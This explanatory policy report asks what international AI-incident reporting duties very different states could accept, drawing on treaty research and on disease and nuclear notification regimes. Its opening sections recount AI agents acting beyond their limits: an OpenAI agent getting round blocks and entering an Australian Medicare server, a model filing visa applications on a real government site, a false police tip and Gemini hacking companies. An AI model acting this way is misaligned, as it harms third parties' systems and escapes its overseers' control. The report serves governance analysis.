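# Minimum international obligations on AI harms: what very different states could all accept

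## What a minimum obligation is and why AI harms raise the question

A minimum international obligation is a duty that every party to an agreement between states must meet, whatever further duties some of them take on. States have accepted such duties for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, pollution at sea and chemical weapons. Many of these duties only require a state to tell the others when something has gone wrong, keep an office that can be reached at any hour, or report its holdings on a fixed schedule. No comparable duty covered harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when an AI system built in the United States broke into a government website in Australia.

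### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, asked an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps, here by searching the internet) to research public spending on medicine. The agent used an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was repeatedly blocked and looked for ways around the blocks, one of which led into a statistics portal for Medicare, the Australian national health insurance system run by the agency Services Australia. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public interface without an account or password. It read program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or other personal information.

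Accounts of how long Australia waited to hear about the breach range from one month to nearly three, mostly because they start counting at different points. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) count one month, starting from OpenAI's discovery of the breach. First-hand statements settle the dates. In *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June and the first notice to 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. It dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

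| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and alerts the national cyber security centre | 88 |
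| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The notice came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had it on record. OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, in what the agency calls a daily sweep.

Albanese told reporters that both the delay and the manner of the notice were unacceptable, and that he had said so to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI apologised for the access in a statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Albanese then softened his criticism, calling the company very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare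 system* (2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, quotes him as saying the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon promised immediate notice in future and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He also said the company had found the case while reviewing its training incidents, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm.

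Despite the apologies, OpenAI had missed no international deadline, because no treaty required the company, or the United States as its home state, to tell Australia anything. International law does hold that a state should not knowingly let its territory be used to injure another, but that principle sets no deadline, form or recipient for a warning about a private company's software. Fischer and Presta note that no US federal statute clearly requires companies to report such events, and the US state and European laws that do require some reports direct them to authorities in those jurisdictions, not to the Australian government. OpenAI therefore decided for itself whether, when and whom to notify.

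Australia has begun work on a national rule. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that in November, after a rapid review, the government agreed to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety events and to explore legal protection for developers who come forward. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date. Even if Australia passed such a law, it would bind foreign developers only as far as Australia could enforce it, and it would not help the next country whose server an agent enters. The government seems to recognise this, as the review's *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), mention Australian work on a global approach to common standards for reporting safety incidents.

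### The working parts of an obligation

Older treaties supply most of the vocabulary for such a standard. A state that an agreement legally binds is a state party to it.

- A minimum obligation is a duty that every state party must meet, whatever else some of them accept. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must state whether it has chemical weapons, even if the answer is no.
- A notification is a report to other states or an international body about a particular event. Under a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, a state whose reactor releases radioactive material must warn the states that the release may reach.
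- A declaration is a report at fixed times about what a state possesses or does, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare certain chemical plants every year.
- A trigger is the condition that makes a report compulsory. "An AI agent entered another government's server without permission" would be a trigger, and the Medicare breach would have met it.
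- A contact point is the national office that must be reachable to send and receive notifications. The International Health Regulations, the main agreement on disease outbreaks, require one that is accessible at all times, a standard that a tip-off inbox with a daily sweep would fail.
- Verification is the means by which others check that a state has met its duty. International inspectors visit declared chemical plants and compare what they find with the paperwork.
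- Depth is how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done without it. A ban on chemical weapons is deep for a state with a stockpile and nearly free for a state that never wanted one.
- Participation is how many states, and which ones, an agreement binds. An AI agreement with 150 parties would look impressive and miss much of its purpose if the United States and China stayed out.

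A treaty's depth is how much it requires its parties to change what they do, which is easy to confuse with how well they comply. If a treaty requires only what its parties already do, they will comply perfectly and nothing will change. A treaty that requires more can have a compliance gap, a lasting difference between what it requires and what its parties do.

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The line between them is not obvious in practice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic, another American developer, was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete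 visa applications over several months. The department processed none of them, so by the definitions above this was at most a near miss. Under American federal guidance from October 2026, however, an agent's significant uninstructed actions against its operator's controls count as an incident whether or not they affect anyone outside.

### Sending a report and preventing a harm

A duty to act requires a state to do a specific thing, such as sending a report, while a duty to achieve a result requires it to ensure an outcome, such as that no AI agent based in the country ever breaks into a foreign system. International lawyers make a related distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result.

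The Medicare case suggests why a minimum obligation would probably have to start by requiring governments to act rather than to guarantee a result. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done until it searched the records of what it called billions of runs. A government that promised other governments that no harm would occur would be guaranteeing something that even the developer could not see at the time. Almost any government that has the facts, however, can send a message.

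Even so, a reporting duty does less than it may seem to, because a deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten the time before discovery. Suppose a rule had required notice within 72 hours of discovery. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, so its notice would have been due by 15 August, at least 26 days before the email went out. But the rule would not have shortened the weeks before discovery. In another case that Hoefer recounts, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before detection.

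The remaining gain was probably worth having in Australia. Services Australia was repairing and hardening its systems by 14 September, three days after its staff saw the email. Until then, anyone else who found the weakness could presumably have exploited it, so each week of earlier notice would have shortened the exposure by a week.

Some duties fall between the two kinds. One Australian proposal would make a company criminally liable if its model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent it. A developer that took those steps would not be liable merely because harm occurred. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as "reasonable". Courts in one country can work this out over time, but governments with little trust in each other may interpret the word very differently.

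A duty's legal force is separate from what it requires. A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that consent to it, and a state that breaks one is legally answerable to the others, though often no court can hear the case. A political declaration, which is unrelated to the regular declarations defined above, records what governments intend. Governments can agree on one in weeks and usually need no vote in parliament, but a state that ignores it breaks no law. A declaration can still establish wording and practices that a treaty later adopts. A company's pledge to a government, such as the accord on AI controls that OpenAI, Google and others signed with the White House in September 2026, is neither a treaty nor a political declaration, and it gives other countries no rights.

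### How states differ

The same duty can burden one state far more than another. The clearest divide is between states that host frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and states that only use those models. Under a notification duty, the host state would do most of the reporting on an event like the Medicare breach, and the user state would receive most of the warnings. User states should therefore like such a duty more than hosts do, but they may not press hard for it. Pearlman describes an Australian government that wants American AI companies to invest in the country even as it considers regulating them.

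Regulatory capacity matters for receiving reports as well as for sending them. Australia is a rich country with an AI safety institute, a national cyber agency and a 24-hour security operations centre, yet OpenAI's message took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Services Australia has also been slow to send reports. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* examined 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years, and found that it had reported 117 of them, or 71 percent, 50 or more days after learning of them. If an agency with those resources can take 50 days to notify a regulator in its own country, a state with no AI regulator would struggle to meet a short international deadline unless the agreement also provided help.

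Secrecy also complicates notification, because a useful notice explains how the agent got in, and that explanation would help the next attacker. OpenAI's email described a working route into a government server. Australia, which had complained of being kept uninformed, published the recommendations of its own review but not the findings, and Albanese said that anything related to national security would stay confidential. Governments will want control over what a notification contains and who reads it. Companies also have reason to be cautious because, as Hoefer observes, a candid account of what failed helps plaintiffs and prosecutors.

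Military and intelligence use makes this harder. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that state-backed hackers now use AI to find weaknesses faster, and that Australia's cyber agency named groups with links to China, Russia and North Korea. No government will notify another of an intrusion it ordered. An agreement could cover only accidents, but a state could then call a deliberate operation an accident or keep quiet, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the harm was deliberate. Civilian reporting is not always separate from the military either, since in the United States the official in charge of designing a channel for AI companies to report incidents is an under secretary of war.

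States also differ in how far they trust international bodies. The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) reports that Albanese asked countries to set aside their differences on problems such as AI in his September speech to the United Nations. Kwon, in Sydney, spoke of a collective effort by "like-minded countries", a much smaller group. That same September, the United States announced a bilateral channel with China for AI incidents. A government willing to tell a rival directly about an accident might refuse to tell an international secretariat, while a small state without such a channel may have only the secretariat to rely on.

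### Three tests for a proposed duty

These differences suggest three tests for any duty proposed as a minimum. The first is whether very different states can accept it, including the United States and China as hosts of AI developers, a middle power like Australia, and states that have neither developers nor regulators. A duty that suits only countries that already agree with one another may be worth having, but it is not a minimum in the sense used here.

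It also matters whether others can check that an obligation has been met. In the Medicare case, the affected state was badly placed to check. According to the published timeline, Services Australia investigated only after the email arrived. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Australia might never have known there was anything to report. When nobody can detect a breach of a notification duty, compliance depends on the goodwill of the party with the most reason to conceal the incident.

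One question about a minimum obligation is whether it changes what states and companies would have done anyway, which for AI is changing quickly. OpenAI now promises immediate notice, and Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach within days. If every developer did this, a duty to notify would add little. But practice in 2026 was uneven. Fischer and Presta report that after Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

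## The trade-off between how much an agreement asks and how many states join

Since the 1990s, political scientists have debated whether a treaty that nearly every state joins can also change what states do. Governments often win wide participation by asking for little, so asking for more may mean that fewer states join. If this were always true, every state would accept a minimum obligation on AI harms only if it required no state to change its behavior. The evidence, mostly from environmental treaties, suggests that the trade-off holds for some treaty terms but not others. Precise targets seem to deter states from joining, monitoring has no clear effect, and offers of help attract members.

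### Why high compliance can mislead

By the early 1990s, several scholars had concluded that states mostly keep their treaty commitments, even when nobody threatens to punish them. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom largely accepted this description but denied that it made enforcement unimportant.

1. States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.
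2. They therefore tend to choose treaties that require only small departures from what they would have done anyway.
3. A state gains little by cheating on such a treaty, so compliance is high even without punishment.
4. A state has more to gain by cheating on a deeper treaty, so a deeper treaty needs a larger penalty to hold it together.
5. High compliance with existing treaties therefore does not show that states would comply with deeper ones without enforcement.

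The first three steps describe a selection effect, which Downs and colleagues illustrate with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts mistakes at 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and at 15 in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

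The fourth step comes from a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. To protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, each side needs to threaten to suspend it for only two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a 5 percent interest rate, but they illustrate how quickly the necessary penalty can grow as the agreed cuts get deeper.

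Downs and colleagues then looked for deep treaties that had worked without enforcement, and found few. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers they already had or were building. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Trade rules did become much more demanding, and penalties grew with them. A country could once veto a ruling against itself, but governments removed that veto when they created the World Trade Organization.

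The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to fit into this account. One of them, START, cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent and had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what the parties would have done anyway, so the treaty was probably shallower than it looks. That may be right, but their measure of depth depends on estimating what states would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe.

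They were also more cautious about participation than later accounts sometimes suggest. They thought a small group of committed states might set stricter rules than a large one. They also asked whether governments must sometimes choose between solving a problem and building a community of states, and answered, "We do not know."

### Breaches that nobody intended

They aimed much of their criticism at Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally mean to keep their commitments. They admit that statistics cannot prove this, since there is no obvious way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of three neighbours against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think deliberate violations are rare and most apparent breaches have one of three other causes.

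The first is ambiguity. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required early-warning radars to be on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed. It later built one about 700 kilometres inside, which it eventually admitted was a breach. The example can also support the other side of the debate, because the earlier radars may have been a deliberate test of what the United States would tolerate.

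Another cause of non-compliance is a lack of capacity. Any government can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not testing. A government that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. The remaining cause is time, since a state may need years to carry out a promise and may look non-compliant in the meantime.

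Some states also lack the capacity to meet reporting duties. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the parties had fully reported their yearly use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main such chemicals. Most of those that had not reported were developing countries, and an expert group found that countries lacked the technical knowledge to collect the data. Chayes and Chayes call the general record on treaty reporting disappointing, and attribute this to the low priority states give it as well as to weak administration. Many states have also struggled to build the disease surveillance that the International Health Regulations require.

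Downs and colleagues responded by citing violations that neither confusion nor poverty explains. Under the interwar naval limits, the Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced. Members of several international fisheries commissions broke the commissions' catch rules for decades. Rich states could have afforded to monitor their own fleets, but they saw little point in restraining them while other countries' boats ignored the limits.

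Chayes and Chayes accept that important states may refuse strict rules when they doubt that others will comply, and that negotiators then settle for looser ones. This is close to the first two steps of the argument by Downs and colleagues. The two sides disagree about whether a loose agreement leads to a stricter one, and about whether to respond to breaches with help or penalties.

For AI, the better remedy for a failure to report would depend on who failed and why. Services Australia's delays in reporting to Australia's privacy regulator look more like an administrative failure, which training and more staff might fix. Technical assistance would not change the mind of a government that hides an incident to protect a leading company or an intelligence operation.

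### When joining is worthwhile

A state may also stay outside an agreement and still benefit from what its members do. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so an agreement lasts only if each member prefers to stay in and each outsider prefers to stay out. The version of the model below comes from *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization.

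There are *N* identical countries that can reduce a shared pollutant. If country *i* reduces its pollution by *q*, and all countries together reduce theirs by *Q*, its net benefit is

net benefit of *i* = *wQ* − *cq*²/2

Here *w* is what each country gains from one unit of reduction anywhere, and *c* determines how fast the cost rises. A country acting alone reduces its pollution by *w*/*c*, because any further reduction would cost it more than it gains. If *k* countries sign an agreement and maximise their joint benefit, each counts the gain to all *k* members and reduces its pollution by *kw*/*c*, while countries outside the agreement still reduce theirs by *w*/*c*.

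Let In(*k*) be a member's net benefit when there are *k* members, and Out(*k*) an outsider's. The participation condition has two parts:

In(*k*) ≥ Out(*k* − 1), so that no member gains by leaving

Out(*k*) ≥ In(*k* + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining

With the benefits and costs above, the first part simplifies to (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, so an agreement with more than three members is unstable. The second part requires at least two members. With exactly two, an outsider is indifferent about joining. Barrett assumes that it joins, so the agreement has three members, whether the world has ten countries or 200.

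Barrett's figures for ten countries, with *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25, show where the incentive to join runs out.

| Members | Net benefit of each member | Net benefit of each outsider | Total for all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If one of the three members left, it would still receive 4,600 as an outsider to an agreement of two, so it has no reason to leave. A fourth country would lose by joining, because its net benefit would fall from 6,200 to 5,600. The stable agreement therefore has three members and captures only about 12 percent of the possible gain, although all ten countries would be far better off in a full agreement.

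The number three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Under other assumptions in the same report, the number of members ranges from none to all. But when there are many countries, most join only if cooperating would achieve little more than acting separately. When one country leaves a large group, each of the others loses very little. The remaining members therefore relax their own efforts only slightly, which is too mild a punishment to deter anyone from leaving. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a different model and finds that for some problems even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation, while for others 200 can sustain it.

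Under an AI notification duty, members could choose to send warnings only to one another, whereas cleaner air reaches outsiders whether or not they sign. A government that wanted those warnings would then have a reason to join that the pollution model leaves out. But withholding a warning from an outsider could leave a hospital or a government server exposed, and attackers might use that weakness against members too.

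### A worked example with five states

An example with invented numbers shows how depth and participation combine. Suppose each of five states can put anywhere from no effort (level 0) to a great deal of effort (level 10) into reporting AI incidents.

| State | Level without an agreement | Highest level it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 2 |

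A state joins if the required level is no higher than the most it would accept. A joining state that would otherwise do less than the required level moves up to it, and one that already does more stays at its current level. The total change is the sum of these increases.

| Rule | States that join | Change by each state | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at level 2 | A, B, C, D, E | D 1, E 2 | 3 |
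| Everyone at level 4 | A, B, C, D | C 1, D 3 | 4 |
| Everyone at level 9 | A, B | A 1, B 3 | 4 |
| Floor of 2, optional level of 4 | A, B, C, D, E | C 1, D 3, E 2 | 6 |
| The same, but D keeps to the floor | A, B, C, D, E | C 1, D 1, E 2 | 4 |

Every state in the table complies fully with what it has accepted, so the compliance rate is 100 percent under each rule, but the total change varies from 3 to 6. As Downs and colleagues argue, compliance rates don't measure how much an agreement changes what states do.

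Total change also doesn't rise or fall steadily as the required level increases. With a single level of 2, all five states join and the total change is 3. A level of 3 loses E and yields only 2, because C already does that much. A level of 4 also loses E but yields 4. To judge whether a stricter rule is worth losing a member, negotiators need to know what the remaining states were already doing.

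In this example, an agreement with a floor and an optional higher tier does better than any single level, because E does what it can while C and D accept more. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, cite a formal model by Gilligan (2004) that supports the point more generally. In it, the trade-off between breadth and depth appears only when every member has to adopt the same level. If each of the five states accepted its own maximum, the total change would be 13, though a government that hopes for an easier deal has little reason to reveal its maximum.

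The weakness of an optional tier is that states can do less and still stay in. D would accept level 4 if the only alternative were to stay out, but once there is a floor it can remain a member at level 2. If it does, the total falls from 6 to 4, no better than a single level of 4. If C also drops to the floor, the total is 3, and the higher tier has achieved nothing. States therefore need a reason to take on the higher tier and stay there, such as money or information that only its members receive. The Council of Europe's AI convention already gives states a choice, letting each party decide how to deal with private companies.

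In the example, a unit of change counts equally wherever it happens, which is a poor assumption for AI. Suppose A and B host all the frontier developers. Neither the floor nor the optional level would change anything in those two countries, where many of the serious incidents would presumably start. Only the level of 9 would, but it would exclude the three states most likely to need warnings.

### Evidence from ratification records

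Environmental treaties provide a partial test of these arguments, because researchers can compare what each treaty says with how many states ratified it (formally accepted it as binding). Bernauer and colleagues did this for 211 environmental treaties and protocols (supplementary treaties) that were open to every state. They recorded whether each text had certain features and counted ratifications up to 2006. Their statistical model accounts for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

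| Feature of the treaty | Estimated difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical obligations | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

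On these figures, specific obligations reduced participation and assistance raised it. The estimate for developing countries is that treaties with assistance had more than seven times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties without it. Assistance almost certainly does not explain all of this difference. Negotiators are most likely to offer it when a treaty needs poor countries to join, and such treaties would probably have drawn many members anyway. Bernauer and colleagues say they could not fully correct for this problem. Still, the effect was strongest among the poorest countries, which gives some support to the idea that assistance attracted poorer states.

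The result on monitoring is encouraging for a minimum obligation that others can check, but it does not imply that governments would let foreign inspectors into their AI laboratories. Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that most monitoring provisions were too weak to worry anyone. A treaty counts as having monitoring even if it only provides for a committee to review national reports.

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They followed 162 states and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000, recording each year whether each state had ratified each treaty still open to it, for a total of about 538,000 observations. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes.

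The odds that a state would ratify a hard treaty in a given year were almost 24 percent lower than for a soft one. The difference was only about 0.1 percentage points, because ratification in any one year is rare. States whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority were also less likely to ratify, and this was not only because of the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must agree.

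The two studies differ partly because Spilker and Koubi combine features that Bernauer and colleagues separate. Bernauer and colleagues found that numerical obligations reduced ratification, dispute settlement increased it, and monitoring had no clear effect. Spilker and Koubi use a single measure of hardness, which cannot show which feature deterred states. Under this measure, the Law of the Sea Convention counts as hard because it has specific targets and a way to settle disputes, although it has no enforcement provisions. Spilker and Koubi got the same result when they counted any treaty with just one of the features as hard, and concluded that any of them is enough to deter states. But numerical targets alone could also produce this result.

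The two studies also measure different outcomes. Bernauer and colleagues count how many members a treaty had gained by 2006, while Spilker and Koubi estimate the chance of ratification in each year up to 2000. A treaty that states join slowly could look successful in the first study and unsuccessful in the second. Spilker and Koubi also adjust for each state's wealth and political system and for how many others had already ratified. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

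Both studies find that assistance is associated with more ratification. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be, because Spilker and Koubi also co-authored the earlier study and reused its coding of the treaty texts.

Neither study measures depth as Downs and colleagues define it. Numerical targets can be easier to meet than vague duties. For example, a rule that governments must pass on news of a serious AI incident within 72 hours would be specific, but easy to meet for a state that already requires companies to report that quickly. Both studies also cover only concluded treaties, so they leave out proposals that governments refused to negotiate. Bernauer and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter states, because negotiators may have weakened the text beforehand to attract members.

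This evidence gives some reason for an AI agreement to offer help to states with little regulatory capacity, but no good reason to drop monitoring before the talks begin just to win members.

### Whether shallow agreements become deeper

Supporters of a modest first agreement often argue that states can strengthen it later. Chayes and Chayes describe this as a common strategy, with governments starting with light obligations and increasing them as they gain experience. Their main example is the agreements to protect the ozone layer.

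In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised only to cooperate on research, information and national policies, within their means. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required them to cut their use of CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs altogether by 2000 and added other chemicals to the protocol. Many states still joined. Bernauer and colleagues count 164 ratifications of the protocol by 2006, and give much of the credit to the fund that helped developing countries pay for the change.

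The obligations clearly became stricter, but it is less clear how much the early ones changed what states did. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before the protocol was ratified. They also quote a 1994 study by Murdoch and Sandler, which concluded that the treaty formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make. If so, the protocol was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, despite its demanding text.

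That objection is stronger against the first cuts than against the ozone agreement as a whole. The critics wrote only a few years after the 1990 decision to end CFC use, when much of its effect was still to come. Developing countries received money to give up chemicals they might otherwise have kept using, so they plausibly had to change more than the early figures suggest.

It is also hard to know how much the Vienna Convention contributed to the later agreement to cut CFCs. Scientists became more certain about the damage from CFCs between 1985 and 1987, so governments might have agreed to cuts without it. The convention did at least commit them to share research while the evidence was improving.

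Climate change is a less favourable case. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, states accepted only minor obligations, mainly to report on their emissions and submit to review. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set numerical limits on emissions for a group of mostly industrialised countries. Bernauer and colleagues count 170 ratifications of the convention and 109 of the protocol by 2006. Their model predicts only 64 ratifications for a treaty with Kyoto's design, but many of the states that ratified Kyoto had no target to meet.

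The United States joined the convention but never ratified Kyoto, so Kyoto's stricter obligations did not bind one of the largest polluters. This resembles the five-state example when a state declines the higher tier, except that the United States was one of the countries whose participation mattered most. Spilker and Koubi cite research by Yamagata and colleagues that links industrialised countries' reluctance to ratify Kyoto to the obligations they would have taken on.

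Mediterranean states tightened their agreements on pollution in steps, with a convention in 1976, a protocol on pollution from land in 1980 and another on protected areas in 1982. Chayes and Chayes cite these as examples of their step-by-step strategy. But Downs and colleagues call the wider Mediterranean Plan "an embarrassing failure", because governments had reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution kept increasing.

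Three cases cannot establish when a first agreement will lead to a deeper one. Ozone probably went better than climate because industry could replace a limited group of chemicals, while cutting carbon emissions affected almost the whole economy. Barrett's work also suggests that the number of states able to cooperate depends on the problem. An AI reporting duty may be closer to ozone, since sending a notice costs little. A later duty to restrict what frontier developers may build would cost their host countries much more, so a successful reporting duty would be weak evidence that those countries would accept it.

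Negotiators can make some later changes easier by putting technical details in an annex. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties whose parties can change such an annex by vote without ratifying a new treaty, though individual states can often opt out. This would suit a list of reportable AI incidents, because a list drawn up in 2026 could soon be out of date. An annex is less useful when a major state objects to the direction of the whole agreement, because that state can opt out or leave.

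## Reporting an event: disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents

Two agreements already require states to warn others quickly of dangerous events. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR) of 2005, states tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that may spread abroad. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, they warn one another about radioactive releases. Each binds more than 130 states, including the United States, China and Russia, which shows that many states will accept a duty to notify. It is less clear that they will report when doing so would hurt their interests. WHO can act on news from other sources and ask a government that has not reported to explain, while the nuclear convention relies mostly on the state that had the accident to report it.

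### How the health regulations work

The regulations set out what should happen between the first unusual illness and a message to WHO's headquarters in Geneva.

1. Local health workers look for illness or death above the level they would expect for the time and place, and report it immediately to the next level of the health system.
2. National officials assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours.
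3. They use a decision test in Annex 2 of the regulations to determine whether the event is one that WHO must hear about.
4. If it is, the state notifies WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, through a contact point called the National IHR Focal Point.
5. The state then keeps sending what it knows, including case numbers, laboratory results and the measures it has taken.

The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains the Annex 2 test. States must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For these diseases, a single case is enough. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

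- Is the harm to people's health serious?
- Is this kind of event unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Could it well spread to other countries?
- Are other countries likely to restrict trade or travel because of it?

A state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the four questions is yes. States must always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. The questions also cover contaminated food, chemicals and radiation.

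A list of named diseases is easy to apply, but it cannot include an unknown disease. The four questions can cover a new disease, though officials have to decide what counts as "serious" or "unusual". An AI agreement could also combine a short list with a few questions.

An event is reportable if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. WHO's director-general decides separately whether it is an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts. The public summary from the CDC, the US public health agency, blurs the two decisions by presenting the four questions as the test for declaring an emergency.

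The two deadlines give a national government at most 72 hours after it receives an urgent report, but they do not limit how long an outbreak can go unnoticed before then. A deadline that starts at discovery has the same weakness for AI incidents, as the Medicare breach showed.

### What WHO can do when a state is silent

WHO can use reports from doctors, news media, researchers and other states without waiting for a government to come forward. It must then ask the state concerned to verify them. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or acknowledge the request and provide whatever information it has.

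In the regulations, "verification" means that the state itself confirms what is happening on its territory. WHO cannot send inspectors into a country that refuses them, whereas chemical weapons inspectors can be sent in despite a refusal in some circumstances. WHO can offer to help assess the event. If the state declines and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states. The 2024 amendments introduced "should" in place of "may" in the 2005 text.

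WHO can also learn of an outbreak from other governments. A state that finds an imported case must tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. A government that hides an outbreak can therefore be exposed when an infected traveller is diagnosed in another country.

WHO also generally may not pass a state's notification on to all other states until one of several conditions is met, such as WHO declaring an emergency, WHO confirming international spread, or evidence that control measures are likely to fail. It can still send states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to talk to WHO early, when it is unsure what it has found, but it can also leave other states waiting for details.

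### Ebola in 2026: an easy test and a late start

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a less common relative of the virus behind most large Ebola epidemics. Ebola is on the list of diseases that officials must always assess, so the four questions applied from the first confirmed case.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
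|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes | Nearly half of confirmed patients later died |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | The virus is rare, and no approved vaccine or treatment targets it |
| Risk of international spread? | Yes | The worst-affected province, Ituri, borders Uganda, which soon had cases |
| Risk of trade or travel restrictions? | Probably | Governments restricted travel in earlier Ebola outbreaks |

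An official who knew only that a patient had the virus could have answered yes to the first two questions, which was enough to require notification. The test was easy to apply, but officials applied it late. According to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026), the first infections probably occurred well before May, although experts still disagree about when.

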